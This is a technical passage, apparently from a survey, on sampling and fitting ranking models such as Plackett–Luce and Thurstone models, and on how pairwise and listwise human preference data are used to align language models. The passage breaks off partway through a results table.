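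For N samples, n documents and k positions, the first two versions of PL-Rank take time proportional to N × n × k, because they revisit every document at every position. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Learning-to-Rank at the Speed of Sampling*, removed this repetition. At each position, the probabilities of the documents still available differ only in their numerators. The new version, PL-Rank-3, therefore adds up the other factors once per ranking and reuses the totals for every document. Including the sorting, the time is proportional to N × (n + k log n). These are the minutes per pass through Istella, which has an average of 315 documents per query, with 100 samples:

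| Positions k | PL-Rank-2 | PL-Rank-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.96 | 1.24 |
| 25 | 6.72 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 27.07 | 1.72 |

Longer rankings still need more samples. PL-Rank-3 did better with 1,000 samples than with 100 on all three data sets when k was 50 or 100, but 100 samples were enough on two of them when k was 5 or 10. Oosterhuis takes this as a sign that the gradient estimates vary more for longer rankings.

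The faster version also has a numerical weakness. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026) reports that PL-Rank's intermediate totals can become extremely large or small, which causes severe instability over many passes through the data. For example, the published algorithm subtracts the chosen document's weight from the total after each choice. If there are only two documents and the chosen one scores 20 points higher, its weight is about 485 million times as large, and the subtraction gives zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The next step then divides by that zero.

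Their replacement uses baselines and computes part of the average exactly. The expected quality of the first position is a sum over only n documents, so one version calculates it directly and samples only the later positions. Another version averages over the last choice in every partial ranking. Oosterhuis and colleagues report that the replacement converges faster and produces better rankings than PL-Rank, without taking more time on graphics processors.

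### Sampled rankings in language model training

Several language model projects from 2025 and 2026 draw rankings this way but learn from them with simpler methods than PL-Rank. *Reasoning to Rank* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to recommend products. The model reasons about each candidate product separately, and an added output layer turns the reasoning into a score. During training, the system draws a Plackett–Luce ranking from the scores and uses the ranking's NDCG as the reward. REINFORCE trains the output layer, and PPO, which limits the size of each update, trains the language model.

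Their published objective weights every token of reasoning about every product by the same NDCG, without a baseline, so good reasoning about one product also reinforces poor reasoning about another in the same list. Oosterhuis's first step addresses this problem. Zheng and colleagues chose PPO because they expected high variance from REINFORCE. They report the best or nearly the best NDCG on three Amazon data sets and one from an advertising system. The simpler estimator can therefore work, though PL-Rank's credit assignment might reduce the number of samples it needs.

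*PLR* draws many orders of the prompt's examples, scores each one, fits a new Plackett–Luce distribution to the best ones, and repeats, all without a gradient. *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models* (2025) considers models that can fill in a text's tokens in any order. One of its variants chooses the next tokens by Plackett–Luce sampling, with an extra "stop" option that lets the number of tokens vary.

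Plain policy gradients still have high variance on long lists. *Credit-assigned Policy Gradient for Early Stage Retrieval in Two-stage Ranking* (2026) used large batches to control this variance, and found that the scale of the loss grew in proportion to the number of items retrieved. *RewardRank* (2025) includes a comparison method that draws Plackett–Luce rankings, scores them with a learned reward model and subtracts a baseline.

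### What a sample of rankings can estimate

Sampling avoids the factorial for questions such as "how often does A beat B?" or "how often does C come in the top three?" If the true probability is p, the observed share in N independent samples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). This is largest when p is one half, so it never exceeds:

1 / (2√N)

For 10,000 samples, the limit is 0.005, or half a percentage point, whether the model ranks four responses or four hundred. The same samples can be used to estimate many quantities. Ten responses have 45 pair probabilities and 100 position frequencies, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, implies that 10,000 samples estimate all 145 to within 2.5 percentage points at least 99.8% of the time.

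The probability of one complete ranking is much harder to estimate by counting. If all rankings of ten responses are equally likely, each has a probability of about 0.00000028, so a particular ranking has only a 0.3% chance of appearing in 10,000 samples. The estimate will almost always be zero, which is within half a percentage point of the truth but unusable in a loss that takes its logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. We would need about 36 million samples to see the ranking ten times on average, and the estimate would still have a relative error of about 32%. Reducing that error to 10% would take about 363 million samples.

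Under the Plackett–Luce model, a short product gives the exact probability of any ranking, so there is no need to estimate it by counting samples. Sampling is useful under this model for averages that have no such formula. Some other models lack a formula even for the probability of a single ranking.

### Gaussian noise: Thurstone's model

Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that people compare things by how strongly each one impresses them at that moment, and that these impressions vary around a fixed average. In the usual version for rankings, a judge's score for each response is the response's mean score plus Gaussian noise, and the judge ranks the responses by these scores. Drawing a ranking is as easy as with Gumbel noise, but calculating the probability of a given ranking is harder.

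The ranking ABC requires A's noisy score to exceed B's and B's to exceed C's. Its probability is the integral of the noise distribution over all noisy scores that satisfy both conditions. Only the differences between scores matter, so for n responses the integral has n − 1 dimensions. With Gumbel noise, the integral simplifies to the Plackett–Luce product. With Gaussian noise, it has no general closed form. Researchers rarely used the Gaussian model to rank more than four options before Yao and Böckenholt introduced a sampling method in 1999.

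### Monte Carlo expectation maximisation

Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012), in *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, fit such models without computing the integral. Their method starts from the fact that the fitting would be easy if we could see each judge's noisy scores. With equal, fixed variances, the best estimate of a response's mean would be the average of its noisy scores across judges. Since we see only the rankings, the method alternates between two steps:

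1. Using the current means, draw noisy scores for each judge that agree with that judge's ranking.
2. Set each response's new mean to the average of its drawn scores, and return to the first step.

This is Monte Carlo expectation maximisation (EM). Its first step can use a Gibbs sampler, which starts with scores in the right order and redraws them one at a time. If a judge ranked A-B-C and the current noisy scores are 2.1, 0.9 and −0.3, the sampler redraws B's score from its Gaussian distribution restricted to the range from −0.3 to 2.1. The order never changes, so every draw is usable and the other n! − 1 rankings never need to be evaluated. Drawing all the scores at random and discarding those in the wrong order would, for ten responses, discard nearly all of them.

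Successive draws are similar, so the method keeps only some of them. It also reduces noise by averaging several draws of the same score while holding its neighbours fixed. The sampling error in the new means shrinks as the number of samples or judges grows.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that the log-likelihood is a concave function of the means when the noise has a fixed shape and a log-concave density, such as a Gaussian or Gumbel. So if the sampling is accurate enough, the fitting can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the best overall. The best-fitting means are finite only if, however we divide the responses into two groups, each group has a member that some judge ranks above a member of the other. A single ranking never meets this condition, because no response is ranked above its top one, so raising that response's mean always improves the fit.

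### Results on sushi and election rankings

In simulations with five or ten items, three rounds of the two steps and 4,000 samples were usually enough to recover the order of the means. Azari Soufiani and colleagues also compared the Gaussian model with Plackett–Luce on the sushi survey and a public election, fitting both models to small random sets of rankings. The table gives the Gaussian model's log-likelihood minus Plackett–Luce's on 100 other rankings, with standard deviations in brackets.

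| Rankings used for fitting | Sushi | Election |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −56.1 (89.5) | 91.3 (103.8) |
| 50 | 40.1 (5.1) | 87.4 (30.5) |

Ten rankings were too few to separate the models. With 50, the Gaussian model was clearly better on both data sets. Its lead of 40.1 over 100 sushi rankings means it gave a typical new ranking about 1.5 times the probability that Plackett–Luce did. For the election, the factor was about 2.4.

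The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Gaussian noise, because this version of the model also has a separate fitted variance for each item. A large variance can describe an item that many people love and many others hate, like Kiesler in the APA election. Plackett–Luce has only one number per item, so it can't separate popularity from disagreement. Fitting the variances also removes the guarantee of finding the best fit, because that guarantee assumes the shape of the noise is fixed.

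The method took 13.3 seconds per voter for 100 rounds on an ordinary 2012 computer, and the time grew in proportion to the number of voters. At that rate, all 5,000 sushi rankings would take more than 18 hours.

When the noise is independent, a series of one-dimensional integrals can replace the (n − 1)-dimensional integral for a ranking's probability, which shortens the calculation. The first table lists the probability that the top response's noisy score exceeds x, for about a thousand values of x. The second table is calculated from the first and lists the probability that the second response's score exceeds x and the top response's score exceeds the second's. Each further response needs one more table, which depends only on the table before it. Ten responses take roughly 10,000 multiplications and additions. This method covers the models that Azari Soufiani and colleagues fitted, so sampling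 wasn't the only way to fit them.

The shortcut fails in general when the noise is correlated, because each table would have to cover several earlier scores. A Gibbs sampler can still redraw one score at a time. The example of "dog", "cat" and "feline" requires correlated noise. If all three have equal means and "cat" and "feline" share nearly all their noise, "dog" comes first about half the time, last about half the time and almost never in between, as it does among the judges.

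## Population-proportional alignment: using pair probabilities

Azari Soufiani and colleagues fit their models to complete rankings, but many preference data sets contain only comparisons between two responses, often one per person. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work out what can be inferred from such data about a population whose members disagree, and how to train a policy on the data.

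Population-proportional alignment assumes that every judge has a complete ranking of the n responses, so the population is a distribution over n! rankings. The developer sees only the pair probabilities.

Kim and colleagues use the term population-proportional alignment for the goal that a policy's probability for each response should be close to the share of judges who rank that response first. If 60% of judges favour A and 40% favour B, the policy should produce A about 60% of the time. A policy trained only to maximise reward would always produce A. DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model reduces this preference for A, but usually not by much. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that favours neither response, the best policy produces A 98% of the time, because the 1.5 to 1 ratio of weights is raised to the power 1/β, giving a probability ratio of 1.5^10.

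### What pair probabilities leave open

As we saw earlier, judges split equally between A-B-C and C-B-A produce the same pair probabilities as judges who rank at random, even though none of the first group and a third of the second put B first. With three responses, all the pairs split evenly whenever each ranking is exactly as common as its reverse, so B's share of first choices can be anything from zero to a half (if judges are split equally between B-A-C and C-A-B). More comparisons would make the three 50% figures more precise but wouldn't narrow this range.

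For ten responses, 45 pair probabilities replace the 3,628,799 free numbers in a full distribution over rankings. Asking each judge to name a favourite among the ten would directly estimate the first-choice shares, which have only nine free numbers. However, each judge would have to read ten responses instead of two.

### From pairs to limits on first choices

Pair probabilities do put limits on the first-choice shares. Everyone who ranks A first also prefers A to each of the other responses, so A's share of first choices can't exceed its smallest pair probability. Kim and colleagues write this limit as u:

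u(A) = the smallest of P(A beats B), P(A beats C), and so on

Their policy gives each response a probability proportional to its limit:

p(A) = u(A) / (u(A) + u(B) + u(C) + …)

For ten responses, this requires looking up 90 numbers and never involves the 3.6 million rankings.

Kim and colleagues give an example of two populations with the same pair probabilities. In population 1, one third of the judges rank A-B-C, one third rank B-A-C and one third rank C-A-B. In population 2, two thirds rank A-B-C and one third rank C-B-A. In both, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each with probability 2/3. The limits are therefore 2/3 for A and 1/3 each for B and C, which add up to 4/3.

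| Response | First choices, population 1 | First choices, population 2 | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| B | 33% | 0% | 25% |
| C | 33% | 33% | 25% |

The policy can't match both populations, but in each it gives every response at least 75% of its first-choice share. The 75% is 1 divided by the sum of the limits. Kim and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds for any population, and a developer can compute it from the pair probabilities alone.

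The guarantee is weakest when every pair splits evenly. Each of the n limits is then 1/2, and the guarantee is 2/n, or 20% for ten responses. No method that uses only pair probabilities can guarantee more than 2/n for every population, because half the judges might rank any one of the responses first and the other half might rank it last. Kim and colleagues' method always achieves at least 2/n, because the limits can't add up to more than n/2. Any two responses' chances of beating each other add up to 1, so their limits add up to at most 1.

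The method also reduces what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Suppose 30% of judges rank A-B-C, 45% rank B-A-C and 25% rank C-A-B. The Borda count, which Kim and colleagues show gives the same order as fitted Bradley–Terry scores, puts A first. If the 45% group falsely ranks A last, B wins, and a policy that maximises reward switches from always producing A to always producing B. Under the proportional method, the same lie raises B's probability from 36% to 45%, the group's true share. The general guarantee is looser, allowing a group of 20% to raise its favourite's probability to as much as 60%.

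Proportionality conflicts with majority rule. If 60% of judges prefer A to B, majority rule always chooses A, even though the other 40% prefer B. Kim and colleagues add a parameter that gradually shifts the policy from proportional shares towards the response with the largest limit. If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, that response has the largest limit.

### Films, colours and writing styles

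Kim and colleagues first tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, from which they drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons at a time. For each film, they divided the policy's probability for that film by the share of people who ranked it first. They used the lowest of these ratios to measure proportionality, and it equals 1 for a perfectly proportional policy.

The proportional policy scored 0.49 on proportionality, and its choices beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time. RLHF's choices beat a random film 78% of the time, but its proportionality score was zero because it never recommended at least one film that some people ranked first. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which uses pair probabilities to find a policy that no rival policy can beat more than half the time, had almost the same result.

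The limits averaged 0.189, almost four times the 0.05 that the first-choice shares of 20 films must average. Kim and colleagues consider this meaningfully tight, but the limits add up to about 3.8 and guarantee a proportionality of only 0.26.

Nobody can list every response that a language model might write, so the smallest pair probability has to be learned. Kim and colleagues train a model to pick, for each response, the alternative most likely to be preferred over it, and then train the policy towards the resulting limits. They report that this takes about as much computation as RLHF and more than DPO.

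They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on three tasks. The first asked for a favourite colour out of ten, with 1,000 simulated judges. The other two used 52,000 general prompts and two groups of simulated judges, split 80% to 20%. In one of these tasks, the groups differed over whether they preferred elementary or expert answers, and in the other, friendly or unfriendly ones. The win rates below are against the untrained model.

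| Task | Proportional method, win rate | Proportional method, proportionality | DPO, win rate | DPO, proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 61.6% | 0.09 | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 0.14 | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Style | 84.0% | 0.50 | 84.8% | 0.38 |

The proportional method beat DPO on proportionality each time, but its scores are far below what the theory allows. A model that named one of the ten colours at random would score at least 0.10, because it would give each colour a probability of 10% and no share can exceed 100%. The other two tasks have only two groups, so the shares can be calculated exactly from the pair probability and a perfectly trained policy would score 1. Missing information can't explain the scores of 0.14 and 0.50 on those tasks. Measurement error may be part of the reason, since GPT-4.1 classified the model's answers by group, which Kim and colleagues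 say introduced noise. The penalty for drifting from the original model may also have kept the policy from reaching its target. Kim and colleagues describe the experiments as initial evidence and say that measuring proportionality in language models is still an open problem.

### Tables that no population could produce

Different populations can produce the same table of pair probabilities, and some tables can't come from any population. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.9. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of these three statements, so in any population the three probabilities add up to at most 2, but here they add up to 2.7. *Matrix Rationalization via Partial Orders* (2024) uses the name "matrix rationalizability problem" for deciding whether a table comes from a distribution over rankings.

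For three responses, the possible tables form a solid shape. Each table is a point in a cube, with the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A as its coordinates. A single ranking makes each coordinate 0 or 1, so its table is a corner of the cube. The six rankings give six of the eight corners, and the other two are circular results that no ranking can produce. A population's table is a weighted average of the six ranking corners, so it lies in the solid with those corners, called the linear ordering polytope. This solid fills two thirds of the cube and contains the tables whose coordinates add up to between 1 and 2.

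Models that add random noise to scores can't produce a table outside this shape, even if the noise is correlated. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) explains that comparing random scores is equivalent to drawing a ranking from some distribution, a result that goes back to Henry Block and Jacob Marschak in 1960.

With more responses, the polytope soon becomes too complicated to describe. Each of its flat faces (facets) corresponds to an inequality that a table must satisfy. Eight responses have 40,320 rankings, and *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) cites a count of at least 488,602,996 facets for their polytope. *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022) says a manageable description appears to be out of reach.

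No shortcut is likely to work for every table. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) proves that testing whether a table comes from a distribution over rankings is NP-hard. The proof uses the linear ordering problem, where each possible pairwise result has a value and the goal is to find the ranking with the highest total. Finding the central ranking of a Mallows model with the Kendall distance is one example. The total is a linear function of the pair results, so its maximum over the polytope is at a corner, which is a ranking. By a general theorem, a polynomial-time test for whether a point is inside the polytope would also give a polynomial-time way to find this maximum, which is an NP-hard problem.

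Short lists are still manageable. For nine responses, a computer can use linear programming to search for nonnegative ranking probabilities that reproduce the 36 pair probabilities, even though there are 362,880 rankings. For 20 responses, there are far too many rankings to do this.

Testing is easier if we know how often judges choose each response from every possible subset, not just from pairs. *MILP the Gap* (2026) uses a theorem that reduces the test to checking that certain sums and differences of these choice probabilities are never negative. Each sum or difference is the implied probability that one particular set of responses ranks above a given response and all the others rank below it. The number of checks grows exponentially rather than factorially with the number of responses. Nine responses require 2,304 checks, but judges must also choose from hundreds of subsets to supply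 the data.

Kim and colleagues avoid this test by using only the limits. Finding the exact set of possible first-choice shares requires splitting the table into one part for each group of judges with the same favourite, and each part must lie in the polytope. Without that last requirement, judges could contradict themselves on the other pairs, and the limits would describe the possible shares exactly. The limits can still show that some tables are impossible. In the example with probabilities of 0.9, each response has a limit of 0.1, so at most 30% of judges could have a first choice, but every judge must have one.

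### Majority cycles

A table can come from a real population and still be impossible to represent with scores. The three judges who rank A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B produce such a table. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, so the three probabilities add up to exactly 2. The proportional method handles this case perfectly, because each limit is 1/3 and the limits add up to 1.

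Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no pair is tied, there are scores that put the majority's choice higher in every pair exactly when the majorities contain no cycle. (Matching the sizes of the majorities is a stricter requirement.) They also prove that any longer cycle implies a cycle of three, so it's enough to check triples.

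For three responses, cycles are uncommon. When Liu, Long and colleagues drew the shares of the six rankings at random, about 6% of the populations had a cycle. But the probability rises quickly with the number of responses. If at least three labellers each rank n responses at random, the probability of a cycle is at least:

1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A simple argument gives a bound of this kind for three labellers. They can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, which is one in eighteen. Now divide a longer list into separate groups of three. The orders within different groups are independent, so the probability that none of them has a cycle is 17/18 multiplied by itself once for each group. For nine responses, this gives at least a 16% chance of a cycle, and for 300 responses at least 99.6%.

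Liu, Long and colleagues extend the result to labellers whose rankings follow a Plackett–Luce model with weights between fixed bounds. Their conclusion that reward models are fundamentally unable to capture human preferences fully goes further than the theorem supports. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the population's pair probabilities are exactly those of Bradley–Terry, which a reward model can represent perfectly. The cycles come from asking only a few labellers, and the theorem's constants depend on the number of labellers. With enough labellers, the majorities follow the weights and the cycles disappear, unless some weights are equal. Cycles that persist in a large population must have a different cause, such as groups with conflicting rankings.

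For populations whose preferences form cycles, Liu, Long and colleagues recommend NLHF. They prove that its best policy produces a mixture of responses unless one response beats each of the others in a majority vote. They also prove that such a winner becomes less likely as the number of responses, n, grows. With three labellers, the probability of a winner falls roughly as 1/√n. But a mixture needn't be proportional, as NLHF's score of zero on the film data shows.

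### Mixtures of scoring models

A mixture model is a compromise between a single set of scores and a probability for every ranking. It assumes a few groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce scores and its own share of the population. For ten responses, the model has 19 free parameters with two groups and 29 with three. Two groups with opposite scores can represent a population split between A-B-C and C-B-A, which a single Plackett–Luce model can't.

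Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fit such mixtures to choices made by language models. They asked seven models to compare every pair among 50 items on each of four tasks. In two tasks, the models made judgments about which joke is funnier or which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice (from the Moral Machine survey). In the other two, they answered factual questions about which city has more people or which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers presented each of the 1,225 pairs in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt.

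First, they tested whether one set of scores could explain the answers. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, a single scoring model with the same noise for every item implies that A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. The models' answers broke this rule far more often than chance would explain, even when the prompt and the order of presentation stayed the same.

Their mixture has up to five components, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores and rate of random guessing. They summarise each fit by an effective number of components, which is 1 if a single component has all the weight. On the Moral Machine task, this number ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for people's answers. The largest human component, with 59% of the weight, represents a preference for protecting children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, represents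 a preference for protecting doctors and executives.

To check that extra components weren't just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into fifths and predicted the comparisons in each fifth using a mixture fitted to the other four. In most cases, the mixture predicted the missing pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with or without random guessing. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for cities and jokes. They say the fits for cities and jokes were close to a single component, but OLMo 3 7B had 4.9 effective components for cities.

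The components don't always reflect differences in values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver as the third-largest of the 50 cities in two components and as the forty-first in the largest component, which looks like confusion about a fact. Mixtures also don't explain every inconsistency. On the Moral Machine task, Gemma 4 31B failed the test for a single set of scores, yet the fit gave it only one component. Four of the 29 fits also failed the study's convergence checks.

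A deeper problem is that the likelihood depends only on how often each item beats each other item. If every pair splits evenly, two components with opposite orderings fit exactly as well as one component that guesses at random, and only the prior assumptions can favour one explanation over the other. Less symmetrical data can be ambiguous too. On simulated data, Chawla and colleagues recovered the true components well in most settings, but less well with five components, highly correlated scores or frequent guessing. They acknowledge that correlated noise could produce the same patterns and that they have no evidence beyond the choices to confirm the components.

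Any mixture of Bradley–Terry models produces a table of pair probabilities inside the linear ordering polytope. Among 50 items there are 19,600 triples, and a computer could quickly check whether the three probabilities around each cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) add up to more than 2. If any sum exceeded 2 by more than chance, no mixture could explain the answers, however many components it had.

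### Two comparisons from the same person

Recording who made each comparison removes much of this ambiguity. For example, each judge could compare A with B and then B with C. In the population split between A-B-C and C-B-A, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C. If all six rankings are equally common, only a third of the judges who prefer A to B also prefer B to C. For three responses, the answers to every combination of two pairs determine the whole distribution, because two neighbouring comparisons identify each ranking. The share of judges who prefer both A to B and B to C, for instance, is the share who rank A-B-C.

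For longer lists, two comparisons per judge aren't enough without further assumptions. Ten responses have 45 pairs and 990 combinations of two pairs, which give at most 1,035 independent numbers. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) adds the assumption that preferences are linear. It represents each response to a prompt as a vector of d numbers, called an embedding, and each voter as a vector θ of length 1. The voter's utility for a response is the inner product of the two vectors, and the voter prefers the response with the higher utility.

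A comparison then depends only on q, the difference between the two responses' embeddings. It shows which side of a plane through the origin the voter's vector lies on. Count an answer as 1 if the voter prefers the response that q points towards, and as 0 otherwise. Averaging over all directions q gives:

average of (answer × q) = c · θ

where c depends only on d. The components of q at right angles to θ cancel out, leaving only θ's own direction. Averaging over voters as well gives the population's average θ, so one comparison per voter is enough to find the response with the highest average utility.

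But one comparison per voter can't measure disagreement. Suppose half the voters have the vector θ and the other half have −θ. The two halves rank the responses in opposite orders, as in the A-B-C and C-B-A example, so every comparison splits evenly, whatever θ is. The average utility is zero for every response, even though some responses divide the voters sharply and others leave them indifferent.

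Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per voter determine the entire distribution of voters. When each voter gives only one answer, voters with opposite preferences cancel out, and the product of a voter's two answers recovers the information this loses. One comparison is enough if the voter also reports whether the preference is strong, for almost any threshold for "strong".

The linear assumption can still allow every ranking. If the embeddings have at least nine dimensions, ten responses can be arranged so that each of their 3.6 million possible rankings matches some possible voter. The assumption helps because each voter's θ stays the same across prompts, so comparisons on one prompt provide information about others. The proof requires prompts and responses whose embeddings differ in any chosen direction, and it assumes exact knowledge of how often voters give each pair of answers.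 With a finite sample, the number of voters needed to estimate any given moment of the distribution (such as its mean or variance) grows polynomially with the number of dimensions, which can be in the thousands for a language model.

The method could not be used on most existing data even if the assumption held. Ge and colleagues note that developers typically collect comparisons without keeping annotators' identifiers, so nobody can tell whether two answers came from the same person.

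## M-AUPO and f-RPO: what longer rankings gain and cost

The methods described so far avoid summing over n! rankings, so computation doesn't stop a developer from collecting rankings of twenty responses instead of two, but the developer still has to decide how many responses are worth ranking, and which ones. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) study both questions with their algorithm M-AUPO in the NeurIPS paper *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*.

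In each round of M-AUPO, a prompt arrives, the algorithm picks up to K of the N available responses, and a judge ranks them. Lee and colleagues assume that the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and that each response's score is a weighted sum of d known features, so the algorithm only has to learn d coefficients. After T rounds, it answers every prompt with the response it scores highest. Its error is the gap in true score between the best response and the one it gives, averaged over prompts.

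### Choosing which responses to rank

A comparison is most informative when its result is hard to predict and past rankings reveal little about the features in which the two responses differ. M-AUPO's simpler version combines the two conditions in a value for each pair:

value of a pair = p(1 − p) · u

Here p is the estimated probability that one response beats the other, and u is the squared uncertainty about the difference between their scores. The value of a list is the sum of its pair values divided by the number of responses.

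There are about 186 billion ways to choose eight responses out of 100, so M-AUPO doesn't try them all. It starts with the most valuable pair, then repeatedly adds the response that raises the list's value most. It stops at K responses, or earlier if every remaining response would lower the value. For eight out of 100, this takes at most 5,523 evaluations.

Suppose the pair A and B has a value of 1, which gives the list a value of 0.5. If C's pairs with A and B have values of 0.4 and 0.3, adding C raises the list's value to 1.7/3 = 0.57, so M-AUPO adds it. If those values are instead 0.2 and 0.1, adding C would lower the list's value to 0.43, so M-AUPO leaves it out. When all the estimated scores are equal, adding a response never lowers the value, so M-AUPO always fills the list. It stops early only when the scores differ, typically because the remaining responses' results are already predictable.

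The rule doesn't avoid near-duplicates. If A and B are very different, a paraphrase of A is also very different from B, and the paraphrase can add more value than a response halfway between them. The example of "dog", "cat" and "feline" showed that the Plackett–Luce model handles lists with near-duplicates badly.

Lee and colleagues also give a version for the full Plackett–Luce likelihood. In this version, a list's value is an average over all the orders in which the judge might rank it. Computing that average again requires a sum over n! rankings, which they approximate. The pair version needs no such average, and they report that it also performed better in their experiments. They also report that M-AUPO improved with larger K and beat existing methods on synthetic and real data.

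In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2025) instead choose lists with a D-optimal design. Given a fixed set of N items and a limited number of rankings to collect, they look for the K-item lists that together leave the smallest range of plausible coefficients.

### From two responses to eight

Lee and colleagues prove that M-AUPO's error is at most about:

(d/T) · √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_T)

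where n₁ is the length of the first list, n₂ the length of the second, and so on. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. If every list has n responses, it simplifies to d/√(nT).

Going from lists of two to lists of eight therefore halves the bound. Alternatively, a developer could keep the same bound with a quarter as many rankings. Because 1,000 pairs and 250 lists of eight both contain 2,000 responses, the developer would need fewer prompts and rankings but the same number of responses.

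The real gain could be larger. Lee and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error below about d/(K√T). That limit falls by a factor of four between K = 2 and K = 8, so it does not rule out an algorithm that reaches the same error with only a sixteenth as many rankings at K = 8 as at K = 2.

Earlier bounds got worse as lists got longer. The bound in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* grows with the square of the list length. Lee and colleagues also list bounds from Mukherjee and colleagues and from Thekumparampil and colleagues that grow with its cube. Going from two responses to eight multiplies the squared bound by 16 and the cubed bounds by 64. This growth can't reflect a real disadvantage of longer lists, since a learner could ignore the extra responses.

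The same bounds contain a factor of e^B, where B limits how large the scores can be. This factor is about 148 when B = 5. It comes from the worst case, in which one response is so much better than another that comparing them provides almost no information. Lee and colleagues remove it from the main term of their bound by analysing an early "warm-up" period separately, without changing the algorithm.

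If all n responses have equal weights and the Plackett–Luce model is correct, as we assumed for InstructGPT's pairs, a ranking of the responses is worth 2(n − H) independent comparisons, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Naming only the best response is worth 2(1 − 1/n) comparisons.

| Responses | Full ranking, in comparisons | Full ranking, per response | Naming only the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
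| 4 | 3.8 | 0.96 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 10.6 | 1.32 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 32.8 | 1.64 | 1.9 |

A ranking of eight responses provides 10.6 times as much information as a pair, between the factors of 4 and 16 from the two bounds. Each response in the ranking contributes 2.6 times as much information as a response in a pair. This per-response advantage grows slowly with longer rankings and can never exceed a factor of four.

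The last column shows that longer lists help little if the judge names only a winner. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) proves a version of this for finding a near-best item. The number of winner-only questions needed grows in proportion to N/ε², where ε is the acceptable shortfall, and list length doesn't change that rate. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) reaches the same conclusion for learning a full ranking.

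An early experiment fits this pattern. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), an algorithm learned reward functions for a driving task and a simulated lunar lander from 25 questions. It learned as well from rankings of three options as from choices of the best of five. By the formulas above, each ranking is worth 2.3 comparisons and each choice is worth 1.6.

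### f-RPO: scores weighted by position

Lee and colleagues analyse a simplified model with fixed features, while Haldar and colleagues train whole language models on rankings of five responses, using a family of losses they call f-RPO. The "f" refers to f-divergences, which measure how far apart two distributions are. Training separates the distribution of higher-ranked responses from the distribution of lower-ranked ones.

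The version based on reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has this loss for a ranking y1, …, yn:

L = Σ ρ(i) · [ e^(−r(yi)) + Σ q(j | i) · r(yj) ]

The outer sum runs over positions 1 to n − 1, and the inner sum over positions below i. The score r(y) is the same as in DPO, so it is zero when the policy and the reference model give a response the same probability. The position weight ρ(i) is proportional to n − i, and q(j | i) is proportional to j − i, so top positions and widely separated pairs count most. Another version, based on total-variation distance, uses the same weights but applies the logistic function to each score.

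The double sum has one term for each pair of positions, or ten for five responses, compared with 120 possible rankings. In fact, the loss needs even less computation. Each term contains only one response's score, so we can add up the weights for each position in advance:

| Position | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight as the higher response | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
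| Weight as a lower response | 0 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.54 |

When every score is zero, training raises the scores of the first three responses and lowers those of the last two. The number of terms grows in proportion to n.

This simplicity limits what f-RPO can learn about a population. If many judges rank the same responses, the average loss depends only on how often each response takes each position. Haldar and colleagues prove that the best policy's scores preserve the true order, but they assume a single true order exists. In the population split between A-B-C and C-B-A, the reverse-KL version gives B a weight 1.75 times that of A or C, a larger error than with the full Plackett–Luce likelihood.

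### Results on rankings of five

Haldar and colleagues took 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and had five model configurations answer each one. They deliberately included a weak model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, alongside models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The responses were ranked by their scores from one reward model, so the experiment contains no disagreement between judges.

They also removed every list in which two neighbouring responses had scores less than 0.5 apart. This left 2,279 of 3,854 complete lists, with 1,675 for training and 369 for testing. The results apply to clearly separated responses, but real lists would contain many responses with closer scores.

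The table shows how well Qwen2.5 models of three sizes ranked the test responses by log-probability per token. Spearman's correlation is 1 if the order matches the reward model's and −1 if it is the reverse. Results for the trained models are averages over five training runs.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
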